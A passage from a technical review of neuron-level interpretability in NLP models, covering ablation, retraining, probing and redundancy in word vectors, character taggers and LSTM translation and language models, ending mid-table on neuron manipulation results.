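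Word vectors commonly encode word frequency, and *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that it shows up strongly in the few directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions can span many dimensions, so having so much of the information in one dimension is a peculiarity of these GloVe vectors. Some much larger models also have single dimensions linked to frequency. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced extreme dimensions in the last layer of many language models to a tendency to predict frequent words.

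Li and colleagues conclude that the networks depended on dimensions 31 and 26 because word frequency is useful. That may be right, but a dimension could also dominate because its values are large. Large inputs tend to gain influence quickly during training because the change to an input weight is proportional to the input value. Zeroing a large value also disturbs the network more than zeroing a small one. Replacing dimension 31 with its average value would have helped separate these explanations.

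How much word vectors vary along a dimension is a poor guide to the grammatical information it carries. In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2019) re-expressed 300-dimensional GloVe vectors along new axes, ordered by how much the words vary along them. The top 100 axes held 53% of the variation and the bottom 100 held 10%, but classifiers that identified the top-level grammatical structure of a sentence were right 28.1% of the time with the top 100 and 27.1% with the bottom 100.

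### What retraining added

A tagger trained without dimension 31 works as well as the original. Zeroing that dimension in the original tagger harms its predictions only because the weights had adapted to it. Without retraining, dimension 31 would have looked indispensable and dimension 26 minor.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant. The accuracy of an existing image classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from giving the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, rather than from the loss of information.

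When accuracy survives removal and retraining, the removed information may be either redundant or irrelevant, as Hooker and colleagues point out, and the tagging results alone cannot show which. Part-of-speech accuracy might have held up because the other 48 dimensions also convey frequency, or because a tagger does not need frequency.

In the frequency task, deleting dimensions 31 and 26 raised the error by 18%, from 0.349 to 0.413, still well under half the error with word2vec vectors. Although these two dimensions were the obvious places to look for frequency, a network could still predict it nearly as well from the other 48. Each example in this task is a single word, so the test words were presumably new to the network, and it can't have memorised their frequencies. This is direct evidence of redundancy in the strict sense, which no ablation of the original tagger could have provided.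 The evidence concerns only frequency. Dimension 31 may carry other information that is unique to it, and an experimenter could check by trying to predict its values from the other 49 dimensions.

However, the retrained tagger is a new model, as Hooker and colleagues warn about their own method. The second tagger's dependence on dimension 26 does not show that the first tagger also depended on it. The deletions show what information the word vectors contain, and the importance scores show which dimensions each tagger used.

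This kind of redundancy also occurs beyond small, old word vectors. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Takeshita and colleagues randomly removed up to half the dimensions of vectors representing whole texts and found only a minor loss in search and classification performance.

### Dropout and the higher layers

Li and colleagues also trained networks with dropout at a rate of 0.2, so that a fifth of the activations were zero at any time during training. In these networks, importance was spread more evenly over the input dimensions. With GloVe vectors, dimensions 31 and 26 lost most of their influence on most tasks, though they still stood out in predicting frequency. Li and colleagues present these results as heat maps and give no number for how even the spread was.

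Sajjad and colleagues cite this comparison but describe it, slightly misleadingly, as a GloVe model trained with and without dropout. The GloVe vectors were ready-made, and Li and colleagues applied dropout to the networks that read them. Dropout therefore changed which dimensions a tagger depended on, without adding extra copies of the information to the vectors.

Dropout also made the taggers worse. With GloVe vectors, part-of-speech errors rose from 8.8% of words to 14.3%, and the frequency error more than doubled. This may be because extra copies of information take up space. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers the same explanation for small networks trained on artificial logic tasks, where dropout reduced the number of distinct features by up to half, most sharply in the narrowest networks. The taggers' hidden layers of 50 neurons may well have been too narrow to have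 room for the copies.

The lower accuracy also makes the importance scores harder to compare. Because the score is relative, a rise of 0.2 in S gives a score of 2 if S started at 0.1, but only 1 if it started at 0.2. A worse tagger can therefore have lower scores throughout without being any more robust. This would make the whole heat map paler, but it wouldn't explain why the scores of dimensions 31 and 26 fell relative to the others.

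Two other findings limit how much to attribute to dropout. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that dropout protects a network only up to the fraction of units dropped in training, which would be ten out of 50 neurons at a rate of 0.2. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) adapted BERT, a pretrained transformer, to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and found similar redundancy with and without dropout. Some pairs of dimensions did well on their own in both cases, and dropout only slightly increased the number of such pairs. However, BERT's original training had included dropout, so their test removed it only from the final stage of training.

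Li and colleagues also erased hidden neurons. In the part-of-speech tagger, importance was lower and more even in the higher layers than at the input. They infer that the network draws on a few important input dimensions and then spreads the information over many neurons, so that the final decision depends little on any one of them. The difference may partly reflect the size of the values, because the activation function keeps every hidden neuron between −1 and 1, while input dimensions have no similar limit. They did not retrain the tagger after removing hidden neurons. Similar importance across the top layer could mean that neurons duplicate one another, or that each supplies a small part of something that only the whole layer represents.

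### What carries over to recurrent taggers

The GloVe result carries over most easily because it concerns the input. An LSTM tagger given the same vectors receives the same overlapping information about frequency. An experimenter could delete dimension 31 from its input and retrain it in the same way, although a different dimension might dominate.

Retraining the whole tagger would be much less informative for the neurons of a recurrent hidden state than for input dimensions. If an experimenter removes the neuron specialising in B-MISC from a 50-neuron LSTM and retrains the network, another neuron may learn to recognise miscellaneous names from the word vectors. The recovery would show that 49 neurons are enough for the task, but not that any of them had held the information before. Input dimensions are different because a tagger cannot recover information about an unfamiliar word if the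 word's vector lacks it. To look for existing copies of information in a hidden layer, the experimenter has to keep the activations fixed and retrain only a classifier that reads them.

The even importance in the higher layers doesn't rule out specialist neurons in a feedforward tagger, let alone a recurrent one. Li and colleagues averaged importance over all labels, while Xin and colleagues scored each label separately. B-MISC makes up about 1.5% of the words in the CoNLL-2003 test set, so a neuron with an importance of 5 on B-MISC words and 0 on all others would average less than 0.1 and hardly show on a heat map.

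A window tagger also doesn't need neurons that store information about other words, because it receives the neighbouring words directly. It has no recurrence, so an experimenter who removes a hidden neuron by setting it to zero doesn't have to decide whether to pass that zero on to later time steps.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues also applied erasure to recurrent networks, but they erased whole words from sentences to see which ones determined the predicted sentiment. The word "greatest" had an importance of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in a one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network. These scores measure how strongly each network responded to the word, but they don't identify which neurons were involved.

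## Part-of-speech information across the neurons of character-reading taggers

Li and colleagues' taggers looked up a vector for each word. A tagger can instead build the vector from the word's letters, which lets its neurons respond to parts of words, such as the "-ly" at the end of many English adverbs. In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) trained such part-of-speech taggers for 24 languages and scored how well each letter-reading neuron distinguished the parts of speech. They did not remove single neurons from a trained model, so the scores are correlational, but the sum of the scores can still be evidence of redundancy.

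Each tagger had one LSTM for letters and another for words. The letter LSTM had 64 forward neurons, which read a word from its first letter to its last, and 64 backward neurons, which read it from last to first. The final values of all 128 neurons formed the word's vector. The word LSTM read these vectors across the sentence in both directions, and a small classifier turned its output into tags. The taggers used no other word vectors, so all their information about a word's form passed through the 128 neurons. Test accuracy ranged from 86.6% for Vietnamese to 97.8% for Bulgarian.

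Pinter and colleagues chose languages that build words in different ways. Turkish is agglutinative, so it adds a distinct piece for each part of the meaning, as in "ev" ("house"), "evler" ("houses") and "evlerinizden" ("from your houses"). In fusional languages, such as Russian, one ending combines several meanings. Introflexive languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, also change letters inside the word. The researchers expected neurons to pick out parts of speech most easily in agglutinative languages, where each piece looks much the same in every word.

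### The POS-Discrimination Index

The score is called the POS-Discrimination Index, or PDI. For each word, Pinter and colleagues took the absolute value of a neuron's activation at every letter and averaged the results. One forward neuron in the English tagger, for example, averaged 0.42 on "characterizing". They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 16 equal bins and recorded how the words of each part of speech were spread over the bins. The PDI is the mutual information between bin and tag:

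PDI = Σ P(t,b) ln [ P(t,b) / (P(t) P(b)) ]

The sum runs over all tags t and bins b. P(t,b) is the share of words that have tag t and fall in bin b, while P(t) and P(b) are the shares for the tag and the bin alone. The logarithm is natural, so the score is in nats. A neuron scores 0 if its bin gives no information about the tag. The score cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag, which is at most ln T for T tags.

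Suppose there are 50 nouns, 50 verbs and only two bins, and a neuron's average is high on 40 of the nouns and 10 of the verbs. Its PDI is 0.19 nats, out of a maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

In the calculation, Pinter and colleagues counted each distinct word once. They included only words that occurred at least eight times in the training data and had the same tag at least 60% of the time. They excluded six tags, including those for proper nouns, numerals and punctuation, and kept the other 11.

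Unlike Xin and colleagues' sensitivity score, the PDI doesn't use the weights that connect a neuron to the rest of the tagger. It is also based on each neuron's average over the letters, while the word LSTM receives only the neuron's final value. Pinter and colleagues chose the average because a final value doesn't show how a neuron responded to the different parts of the word. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a neuron that stays near 0.8 on nouns and near −0.8 on verbs has the same average on both and would score 0, although it would be very useful to the tagger.

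### Scores that add up to more than the tags contain

The scores were spread widely over the 128 neurons. The top 50 neurons accounted for half the total in the English tagger and the top 56 did in the Coptic tagger, compared with 64 if all scores were equal. For the other languages, the number was between 45 and 56. The top 50 English neurons averaged 0.16 nats each and the remaining 78 averaged 0.10, so no small group of specialized neurons stood out.

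The totals varied much more, from 8.4 nats for Hindi to 71.0 for Tamil, with 16.0 for English and 58.1 for Coptic. Even the lowest exceeds ln 11, or about 2.4 nats, the most information that all 128 neurons together can supply about which of eleven tags applies. If each neuron supplied separate information, the total could not exceed this limit, so some information must be counted more than once because several neurons carry it. This conclusion comes from comparing the totals with the limit; Pinter and colleagues do not draw it themselves.

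Four exact copies of the neuron in the noun and verb example would have a total PDI of 0.77 nats, more than the 0.69 available, though together they carry no more information than one of them. The English total is nearly seven times the limit of 2.4 nats. The real limit is lower, because that figure assumes equally common tags, and a language has far more nouns than prepositions.

This is redundancy in the strict sense, but only partial. The total doesn't show which neurons overlap, or that any one of them could fully replace another. Word length may also explain the overlap. If the letter LSTM starts each word with all its activations at zero, short words may have low average activations in many neurons at once. Prepositions, pronouns and articles tend to be short, so dozens of neurons could score well just by reflecting length.

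### How much of the total is sampling error

Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample are too high on average. Even if a neuron has nothing to do with the tags, chance will put slightly more nouns in one bin and slightly more verbs in another. These accidents always push the estimate up, because it cannot go below zero. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the size of the error to a first approximation. With T tags, B bins and N words it is

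(T − 1)(B − 1) / 2N

*Ranking by Dependence* (2012) already called this problem well known. With 11 tags and 16 bins, the error is 75/N nats per neuron, or 9,600/N for all 128. It matters little when samples are large. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which measures mutual information in such models, found the error very small because the researchers could generate as many examples as they needed. Pinter and colleagues, however, had only the words in each language's treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels.

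Some of these treebanks are tiny. *UDPipe at SIGMORPHON 2019* (2019) lists word counts for 23 of the 24, each covering about 80% of the treebank. The four languages with the smallest treebanks, Tamil, Coptic, Irish and Hungarian, also have the four highest totals. Pinter and colleagues point out that agglutinative languages cluster near the top, but treebank size also explains the exceptions. Irish comes second even though it is fusional. Basque is agglutinative but comes fourteenth, and its treebank is five times the size of the Irish one.

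The N in the formula includes only distinct words that occur at least eight times, so it is smaller than these word counts. Pinter and colleagues don't report it, but Zipf's law gives a rough estimate. Under this law, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If the rarest words occur once, about an eighth of the vocabulary occurs eight times or more. The table compares this estimate with the number of words needed for the total to stay above 2.4 nats after subtracting the error.

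| Language | Total PDI (nats) | Running words | Distinct words needed | Distinct words available (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 71.0 | 7,634 | 140 | 130 |
| Irish | 62.0 | 18,996 | 160 | 290 |
| Coptic | 58.1 | 17,624 | 170 | 270 |
| Hungarian | 47.9 | 33,463 | 210 | 470 |
| Russian | 25.9 | 886,711 | 410 | 9,400 |
| English | 16.0 | 204,839 | 710 | 2,400 |
| Persian | 10.3 | 122,574 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
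| Hindi | 8.4 | 281,948 | 1,600 | 3,300 |

The last column is probably too high. It includes names, numerals, punctuation and ambiguous words, which Pinter and colleagues left out, and languages with many word endings repeat each form less often. The official training sets may also be smaller than 80% of the treebank. The real error may be smaller than the formula gives, though, because the formula assumes that the neurons use all 16 bins, and an average over several letters will rarely be close to 0 or 1. The estimate should therefore exceed the requirement by a comfortable margin before anyone relies on it.

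It is at least two and a half times the requirement for seven languages, so the inference of overlap still holds for them: Russian, Spanish, English, Italian, Arabic, Ukrainian and Chinese. The Russian figure assumes that Pinter and colleagues used the largest Russian treebank. They say they did this for every language with several treebanks except Spanish and Indonesian. A smaller Russian treebank, with 79,989 words, would still be enough.

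The inference fails for Tamil. By the formula, a neuron with no information about the tags would score about 0.59 nats, slightly more than the average Tamil neuron's 0.55. Universal Dependencies' *UD Tamil TTB* page lists no tag for subordinating conjunctions, which leaves ten tags at most and lowers the requirement to about 126 words, but this doesn't change the result. The inference very likely fails for Thai too. The Thai treebank has only 1,000 sentences, and the 850 used for training would need to average 33 words each for the inference to hold.

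The other 15 languages lie in between. Overlap is likely in most of them, since the limit of 2.4 nats is generous, but the totals don't prove it. Hindi and Persian have large treebanks, but their totals are low enough that a modest error would matter. Irish and Coptic have high totals, but the error could be very large.

Subtracting the error doesn't correct the scores for the smallest treebanks, because the formula is unreliable when there are few words relative to the number of bins and tags. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the same correction to undersampled data and got results as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. A better check would be to shuffle the tags among the words and recalculate the PDI. Any remaining score would be sampling error, and the check wouldn't require a formula or an estimate of N.

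The error also makes the scores look more evenly spread than they are, because it adds roughly the same amount to each one. Subtracting it would raise the top 50 English neurons' share of the total only from 50% to about 54%. The top 56 Coptic neurons' share would rise from 50% to about 60%, although the Coptic correction is much less reliable.

Pinter and colleagues were aware of the general problem. They assumed that every neuron gets a minimal score even if it does nothing. In the slides for their talk, they also asked whether they were "quantifying data instead of languages", and they proposed in the paper that future work account for the number of examples.

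### Training with one direction

Pinter and colleagues also trained taggers with the 128 letter-reading neurons divided differently between the forward and backward directions. They tried five divisions, from all forward (128/0) to all backward (0/128), and averaged three training runs for each. The even division had a mean accuracy of 93.85% over the 24 languages. Compared with this, mean accuracy was 0.25 points higher for 128/0, 0.08 higher for 96/32, 0.05 lower for 32/96 and 0.01 lower for 0/128.

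The next table shows the accuracy of three of these divisions and the share of forward neurons among the top scorers, which are the neurons that together account for half the total PDI in the original 64/64 tagger.

| Language | Forward share of top scorers | 128/0 | 64/64 | 0/128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 93.86% | 93.65% | 93.87% |
| Latvian | 42% | 95.10% | 94.69% | 94.61% |
| Tamil | 49% | 87.54% | 86.88% | 85.99% |
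| Coptic | 71% | 93.10% | 92.58% | 92.91% |

In English, four fifths of the top-scoring neurons read backward, but a tagger with only forward neurons did as well as one with only backward neurons. Most of the top-scoring neurons in Latvian also read backward, but the Latvian tagger did better with only forward neurons. In their slides, Pinter and colleagues suggest that it may be a mistake to assume the PDI measures a neuron's importance at all, which ablation can test.

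The gain for 128/0 may come partly from size. One group of 128 neurons has 128 × 128 = 16,384 recurrent weights for each gate, while two groups of 64 have 8,192 in total. The slides call this a major caveat. However, the 0/128 taggers had the same extra weights and showed no average gain, so direction seems to matter too. Most of the 24 languages put their grammatical endings at the end of the word, where forward neurons finish reading. Pinter and colleagues suggest that neurons are better at detecting patterns close to where they stop. Coptic fits this explanation poorly, because it is the only language in the set that favours prefixes but still did slightly better with forward neurons alone.

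An abstract for another version of *Character Eyes* calls these comparisons "ablation tests", which is misleading because each tagger was trained from scratch with the neurons it had. When a 64/64 tagger reads "unhappily", the forward neurons finish on "-ly" and the backward neurons finish on "un-", so the forward neurons don't need to retain the prefix to the end. In a 128/0 tagger, only the forward neurons can supply the prefix, so training will push some of them to retain it through the last letter if it helps with the tag. The word LSTM also learns to work with whatever vectors it gets.

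The 128/0 tagger, trained with forward neurons alone, does slightly better than the original. This shows that one direction is enough for the task, but not that the two directions of a 64/64 tagger hold the same information. Removing the backward neurons from a trained 64/64 tagger could still reduce accuracy sharply, because the forward neurons were trained alongside them and the word LSTM would receive zeros in half its input.

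Pinter and colleagues trained the word LSTM with 50% dropout. This might make the fall smaller if the dropout also covered the inputs, but it would have removed neurons at random rather than a whole direction.

An experimenter could check whether the forward and backward neurons carry overlapping information by applying the masking and retraining tests to the trained 64/64 tagger. This would mean zeroing the backward neurons' final values, then retraining only the layers above the letter LSTM. Pinter and colleagues have published their code, so this would not be hard to try.

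## Predicting word tags from subsets of neurons in translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues ran the masking and retraining tests on LSTMs trained to translate or to predict the next word of a text, but not to tag words. They kept the networks' weights fixed, so a retrained probe could use only information that was already in the neurons.

A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's hidden states to write the translation. The probes used only the encoder's neurons, of which there were 2,000 across two bidirectional LSTM layers. The language models read text in one direction. The English and French training data came from United Nations documents, and the German data came from a speech translation campaign.

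The probes predicted parts of speech, morphological tags (which add details such as person and tense), and semantic tags (such as "location" or "month of the year"). Automatic taggers produced the reference tags for the first two kinds, so accuracy on those measures agreement with the taggers.

### A probe with two penalties

The probe has the same form as the output layer of a tagger. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

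L = −Σ log P(correct tag) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct tags high probabilities. The other two penalize large weights, and their combination is called an elastic net.

The two penalties distribute weight differently across correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe works best when their weights add up to 2. The λ₁ penalty is 2λ₁ however the weight is divided between them. The λ₂ penalty is 4λ₂ if one neuron has all the weight, but only 2λ₂ if each has a weight of 1. If one neuron's values are instead 10% larger, the λ₁ penalty alone puts all the weight on that neuron, because a weight of 1.82 is then enough. The λ₂ penalty alone gives the two neurons weights of about 1.00 and 0.90.

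The λ₁ penalty alone would make the second neuron look irrelevant, although it carries the same information as the first. The important neurons would be hard to pick out with only the λ₂ penalty, because nearly every neuron would keep some weight. Dalvi and colleagues combined the penalties because they expected to find both single specialised neurons and groups that share a property.

They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001 after trying many values on English part-of-speech tagging. This setting lowered accuracy on that task from 94.0% to 93.4%. The λ₁ penalty probably had more influence, because with equal settings it shrinks any weight below 0.5 more than the λ₂ penalty does, and removing the λ₂ penalty changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. Some copies of highly ranked neurons may therefore have ended up near the bottom of the ranking.

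Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022) used a later version of the method in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*. They chose the penalties partly to maximise the difference in accuracy between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons. This may give a sharper ranking, but it means the difference is no longer an independent test of the ranking.

### From weights to a ranking

The ranking algorithm has four steps:

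1. For each tag, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
2. Starting with a small percentage p, take the top neurons that together make up p% of the tag's total absolute weight.
3. Pool the neurons from all the tags, and add any new ones to the end of the ranking.
4. Raise p and repeat until the ranking includes every neuron.

For example, suppose that neurons A, B, C and D have absolute weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for nouns and 1, 2, 6 and 1 for verbs. When p is 50, the noun tag contributes A and the verb tag contributes C. When p reaches 80, both tags add B, so D ranks last.

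The algorithm ignores the sign of a weight because a strongly negative activation can be as informative as a positive one. Neuron 1902 in one of the English models has large positive values on verbs like "supports" and large negative values on past-tense verbs like "misappropriated", so it helps identify both.

This ranking treats rare and common tags equally. The best neuron for a tag that occurs once in a thousand words enters as early as the best neuron for nouns, although it can improve overall accuracy only slightly. The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations, since a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Xin and colleagues' sensitivity score avoids this problem because it also uses the activations.

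### The same neurons, masked and retrained

The next table shows the probe's accuracy on English parts of speech in the translation model, with its original weights (masked) and with new ones (retrained).

| Neurons kept | Masked | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Top 15% | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| Bottom 15% | 17.9% | 84.8% |
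| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Ten per cent of the encoder is 200 neurons, four times as many as in Xin and colleagues' whole tagger.

A new probe trained on only the bottom 10% of neurons (200 neurons) tags 80.6% of words correctly, whereas the original probe scores 15.8% with them in the masking test. That 15.8% is barely better than the 14.3% that probes scored in the search for penalties when the penalties were extremely large, presumably because those probes gave every word the same tag. The original probe gave the bottom neurons little useful weight, and it could do so without losing accuracy because other neurons supplied the information. The gap of 65 points is the experiment's main evidence of redundancy, because the masking test alone could also be explained by the bottom neurons being irrelevant to parts of speech.

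The retrained probes also show directly that different neurons carry overlapping information. The top and bottom 10% share no neurons, yet their probes were right on 89.1% and 80.6% of the same test words, so the two probes must have both been right on at least 69.7% of the words.

For the top 10%, the two tests differ by 19 points because the original weights were suited to a sum over 2,000 neurons. Even after retraining, the top 10% score about four points below the full set, so the other neurons contain some information that these 200 lack.

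After retraining, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by an average of 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 points in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more widely, but warn that the difference may come from the architecture, since only the translation models were bidirectional.

The difference in architecture is a serious problem for this comparison. A language model with two layers and one direction presumably has 1,000 neurons, so 10% of it is 100 neurons rather than 200. If we compare groups of 200 instead, the top and bottom 20% of the language models' neurons differ by 9.9 points on average, less than the 12.8 points for the translation models. The results therefore don't show that either kind of model distributes information more.

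### Parts of speech or just words

A lookup table is more accurate than most of the retrained probes. It gives each known word its most frequent tag and unknown words the most frequent tag overall, and it tags 91.6% of the English words correctly. The probe that uses all 2,000 neurons is only 1.9 points more accurate than the table, and the probe retrained on the bottom 10% of neurons is 11 points less accurate.

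A probe might therefore reach 80.6% just by recognising common words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match "walk" with the tag "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence. Neurons that identify the word do hold part-of-speech information in one sense, because knowing that a word is "the" is enough to know its tag. But the score doesn't show that the low-ranked neurons represent verbs as a category, or that they distinguish "walk" the verb from "walk" the noun. They may instead duplicate information about which word the network is reading.

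The other tasks give stronger evidence for the top neurons, but not for the bottom ones. These are the results for the translation models:

| Tags | Most frequent tag | All neurons | Top 20%, retrained | Bottom 20%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| German parts of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 85.3% |
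| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| French parts of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 80.6% | 75.1% |

In the translation models, the top 20% of neurons predict English semantic tags and German parts of speech better than the word table does, so those neurons carry information beyond each word's usual tag. The bottom 20% never beat the word table in either the translation or the language models. For French morphology, even the full set of neurons does worse than the word table, but the only such case Dalvi and colleagues mention is French parts of speech in the language model.

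A group of neurons may contain grammatical information even if a probe trained on it predicts tags less accurately than a table of each word's usual tag. For example, the group might distinguish nouns from verbs in context but fail to identify many of the words. Testing the probes only on words that can have several tags would be more informative, because knowing a word's usual tag helps less with those words.

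Other experiments confirm that probes can do well by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word a random tag and trained probes to predict it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word. On the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model, a linear probe, the same form Dalvi and colleagues used, correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones.

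Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that classifiers could predict tags well even from LSTMs with random, untrained weights. Classifiers that read the first layer of these networks reached about 93.7% accuracy on English parts of speech, compared with 89.9% for choosing each word's most frequent tag. When the classifiers were trained on only 1% of the tagged sentences, their accuracy fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% from choosing the most frequent tag with the same data. With the same reduction, accuracy for the best trained language model fell by only about two points. Neighbouring words were also easier to identify from untrained networks than from any trained network, which suggests that the classifiers had been memorising combinations of words and their tags.

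These classifiers had a hidden layer, so they could memorise more than a linear probe. Even so, the result suggests checking the bottom 10% of neurons by retraining their probe on a few hundred sentences instead of 20,000. If these neurons carry little more than word identity, the probe's accuracy should fall well below that of a word table built from the same sentences.

Another check would be to train the probe on random tags. Durrani and colleagues did this when they applied the ranking to pretrained transformers, and found a wider gap in accuracy between real and random tags for the top neurons than for all neurons. They did not report the gap for the bottom neurons, which are the ones in doubt here. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped sharply when the network was untrained, so it also depends on the network. This makes the test a less reliable measure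 of the probe alone, but it could still indicate how much information about word identity a group of neurons carries.

### Tags with few neurons and tags with dozens

To see how widely each tag's information was spread, Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the top neurons made up 25% of the tag's total absolute weight. Months took a couple of neurons. The marker for the end of a sentence took fewer than 10, as did adverbs like "where" and "when". Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, and information about locations was also widely spread.

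If all 2,000 neurons had equal weights, 500 of them would make up a quarter of the total weight. So even for tags where dozens of neurons make up that quarter, the weight is fairly concentrated.

Tags that can be predicted from few neurons tend to cover few distinct words. There are only twelve months, and the ten words that most strongly activate one neuron in the English–French model are nine months and "presidential". Nouns include thousands of words with little in common in spelling or meaning, so a probe has to combine many signals to recognise them. The λ₁ penalty may also reduce the neuron count for rare tags, because giving weight to another neuron improves few predictions but adds as much to the penalty as it would for a common tag. This can't explain the low count for sentence ends, which are common.

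A probe may use dozens of neurons for nouns because many of them carry the same signal, or because each helps with different nouns, so a high neuron count doesn't show whether the information is redundant. Retraining a probe for one tag at a time on different groups of neurons would help distinguish these cases.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

The probe ranking orders neurons by how useful they are for predicting tags, but the network's own task is to translate. Dalvi and colleagues' second ranking uses no tags. They divided the training data into three parts and trained a model on each, with different starting weights. A neuron's score was its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two models:

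score(neuron i) = max ρ(i, j), over every neuron j in the other models

Here ρ measures how closely two neurons' activations rise and fall together over the same text. The assumption is that models trained for the same task all learn the properties that matter for it, so an important neuron should have counterparts in the other models.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used a similar score but ignored the sign of the correlation. This is the better choice because an LSTM neuron's sign is arbitrary. Reversing it and the corresponding weights doesn't change the model's output. A neuron that tracked verb tense in their English–Arabic model had counterparts in all three English–French models, with correlations of −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48. The formula that Dalvi and colleagues printed would miss these counterparts.

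They tested the ranking by removing neurons from the translation model and measuring BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the encoder, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing top neurons also did far more harm than removing bottom ones in the language models. Rankings based on a single model, such as one that ordered neurons by how much their activation varied, shared less than 10% of their top 50 with this ranking, and removing their top neurons did less harm.

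Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in the top layer of their encoders, which had 500 neurons. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by two or three. They ran the whole encoder first and set the removed neurons to zero only in the states that the decoder received, so the other encoder neurons kept their normal values.

Many of the top neurons track a word's position in the sentence. In an English–Spanish model, position accounted for 92% of the variation in one of them. Another responded mainly to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Bau and colleagues also ranked neurons by how well they matched a counterpart in every other model, rather than in just one. Position accounted for at least half the variation in 13 of the top 20 neurons in that ranking.

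This looks like redundancy, though the 13 neurons may not be exact copies. One might change mostly at the start of a sentence and another towards the end. Redundancy may also explain why removing the top 50 neurons together is so damaging. A ranking by correlation puts many of the position neurons near the top, so the experiment removes a signal along with many of its substitutes. Removing the same neurons one at a time might do very little harm.

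Bau and colleagues also looked for combinations of neurons that recurred across models. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, and removing it changes many neurons slightly instead of setting a few to zero. Removing five such directions lowered the score by about 15 points, nearly as much as removing 50 neurons. Some of the information the decoder needs therefore appears to be concentrated in a few directions that don't line up with single neurons. The top directions mostly identified particular words, such as "the".

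### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

Dalvi and colleagues then removed neurons from an English–French translation model in the order the tag probes had ranked them. Translation suffered less than when they started from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than when they started from the bottom. Following the semantic-tag ranking did slightly more damage than following the part-of-speech ranking. They didn't test a random order for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the damage had to do with tags.

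So the neurons most useful for predicting tags are not the ones whose removal hurts translation most. Sajjad and colleagues take this to mean that position, conjunctions and punctuation matter more for translation than the linguistic concepts the probes predicted. The contrast is a bit misleading, because conjunctions and punctuation have part-of-speech tags too. Still, a good probe result isn't enough to show that the model depends on a neuron.

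*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this as the main concern about probes in general. Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) examined it in pretrained transformers.

The translation model may use parts of speech even though removing the top neurons for them caused only a modest loss in BLEU. In the retraining test, even the bottom 10% of neurons were enough to predict mostly correct tags. Removing the top neurons therefore leaves a lot of the same information in the encoder, and the decoder may already be using it. The loss could be modest either because the model doesn't need the information or because it gets it from other neurons.

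A better test would remove the tag information from all the neurons at once. An experimenter could find every direction from which a probe can predict the tags, remove those directions, and check that a newly trained probe fails before measuring translation quality. A drop in BLEU would still need careful interpretation, because the probe may have relied on word identity, and removing that information would damage the translation for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

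### Changing a translation by setting neurons

Bau and colleagues also set neurons to chosen values to see whether the translation would change predictably. This can reveal a neuron's influence even if other neurons carry the same information, because an extreme value may outweigh them.

They first looked for encoder neurons that predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. For each word whose translation they wanted to change, they set the best neurons to

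α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the original property, μ₂ is its average for the desired one, and β sets the size of the change. If the averages are 0.3 and −0.2, a β of −1 sets the neuron to −0.2, its normal value for the desired property. A β of −3 sets it to −1.2, which is outside the range that an LSTM neuron can reach.

The table shows their best results for an English–Spanish model. A change counted as a success if the source word then matched a translated word with the desired property.

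| Property | Neurons set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
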